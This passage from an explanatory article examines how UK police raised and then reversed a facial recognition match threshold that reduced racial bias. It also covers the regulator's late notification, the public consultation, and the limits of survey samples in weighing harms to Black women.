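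The British police recorded their reasons and stated the trade-off clearly. According to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, the higher threshold greatly reduced the effects of bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The journalists name the body that raised the threshold, but not the individuals who approved either change.

The public learned of this reasoning only because journalists obtained the documents. The Home Office's summary of the test, published on 4 December 2025, mentions neither the higher threshold nor its reversal. The department and the chiefs' council refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use. However, the summary states that at the police's threshold the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's table, that share is 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the police's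 threshold was probably about 0.80 or lower.

There seems to be little reason to keep the number secret. Parliament's research office, POST, has published the threshold of 0.6 that some forces use for live facial recognition, which scans people in the street, though it uses different software. POST also reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct.

A record makes someone answerable only if another person has the right to read it and ask questions. Adensamer and colleagues draw on Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires a forum that can demand an explanation and may impose consequences. In Britain, the obvious forum was the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data. But the ICO heard about the bias only in late November 2025, about 14 months after the police chiefs did. In its *Statement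 on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called it "disappointing" that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

The regulator has since pressed for better records. Its audits found that police forces needed clearer senior oversight and staff who understood their responsibilities, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. In March 2026 the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* called on every force to test routinely for bias. If each force tested at several thresholds, on the kind of pictures its officers actually use, the results could settle the dispute about lost leads.

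### Asking the public

The government opened a public consultation on facial recognition on the day it published the test results, more than a year after the threshold was raised and then lowered. The consultation ran until February 2026 and covered when police should use the technology and what safeguards they need. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promised a new law and an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

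Consultation can reveal harms that designers overlook, and it makes them explain the trade-off in words that other people understand. This works only if designers ask about a specific choice, not about facial recognition in general. They could explain that a lower threshold finds a few more suspects but returns many more innocent people, most of them Black or Asian, and then ask how many false matches people would accept to find one more suspect.

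Even a good question could produce an unfair result, because most people who would gain from the extra leads face little risk of a false match. The government also surveyed a representative sample of 3,920 adults in England and Wales. Black people are about 4% of that population, so the sample would include roughly 160 Black people, perhaps 80 of them women. Those women's answers would barely change the overall result, even though at 0.80 the software returned false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. The government separately consulted under-represented groups, but this helps only if officials give those answers more weight than a headcount would.

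Unlike a consultation, the promised oversight body could question the people who change a setting soon after they change it. It could have caught the reversal in 2024 only if a rule had required police to report every change of threshold, with the error rates for each group, before the change took effect.
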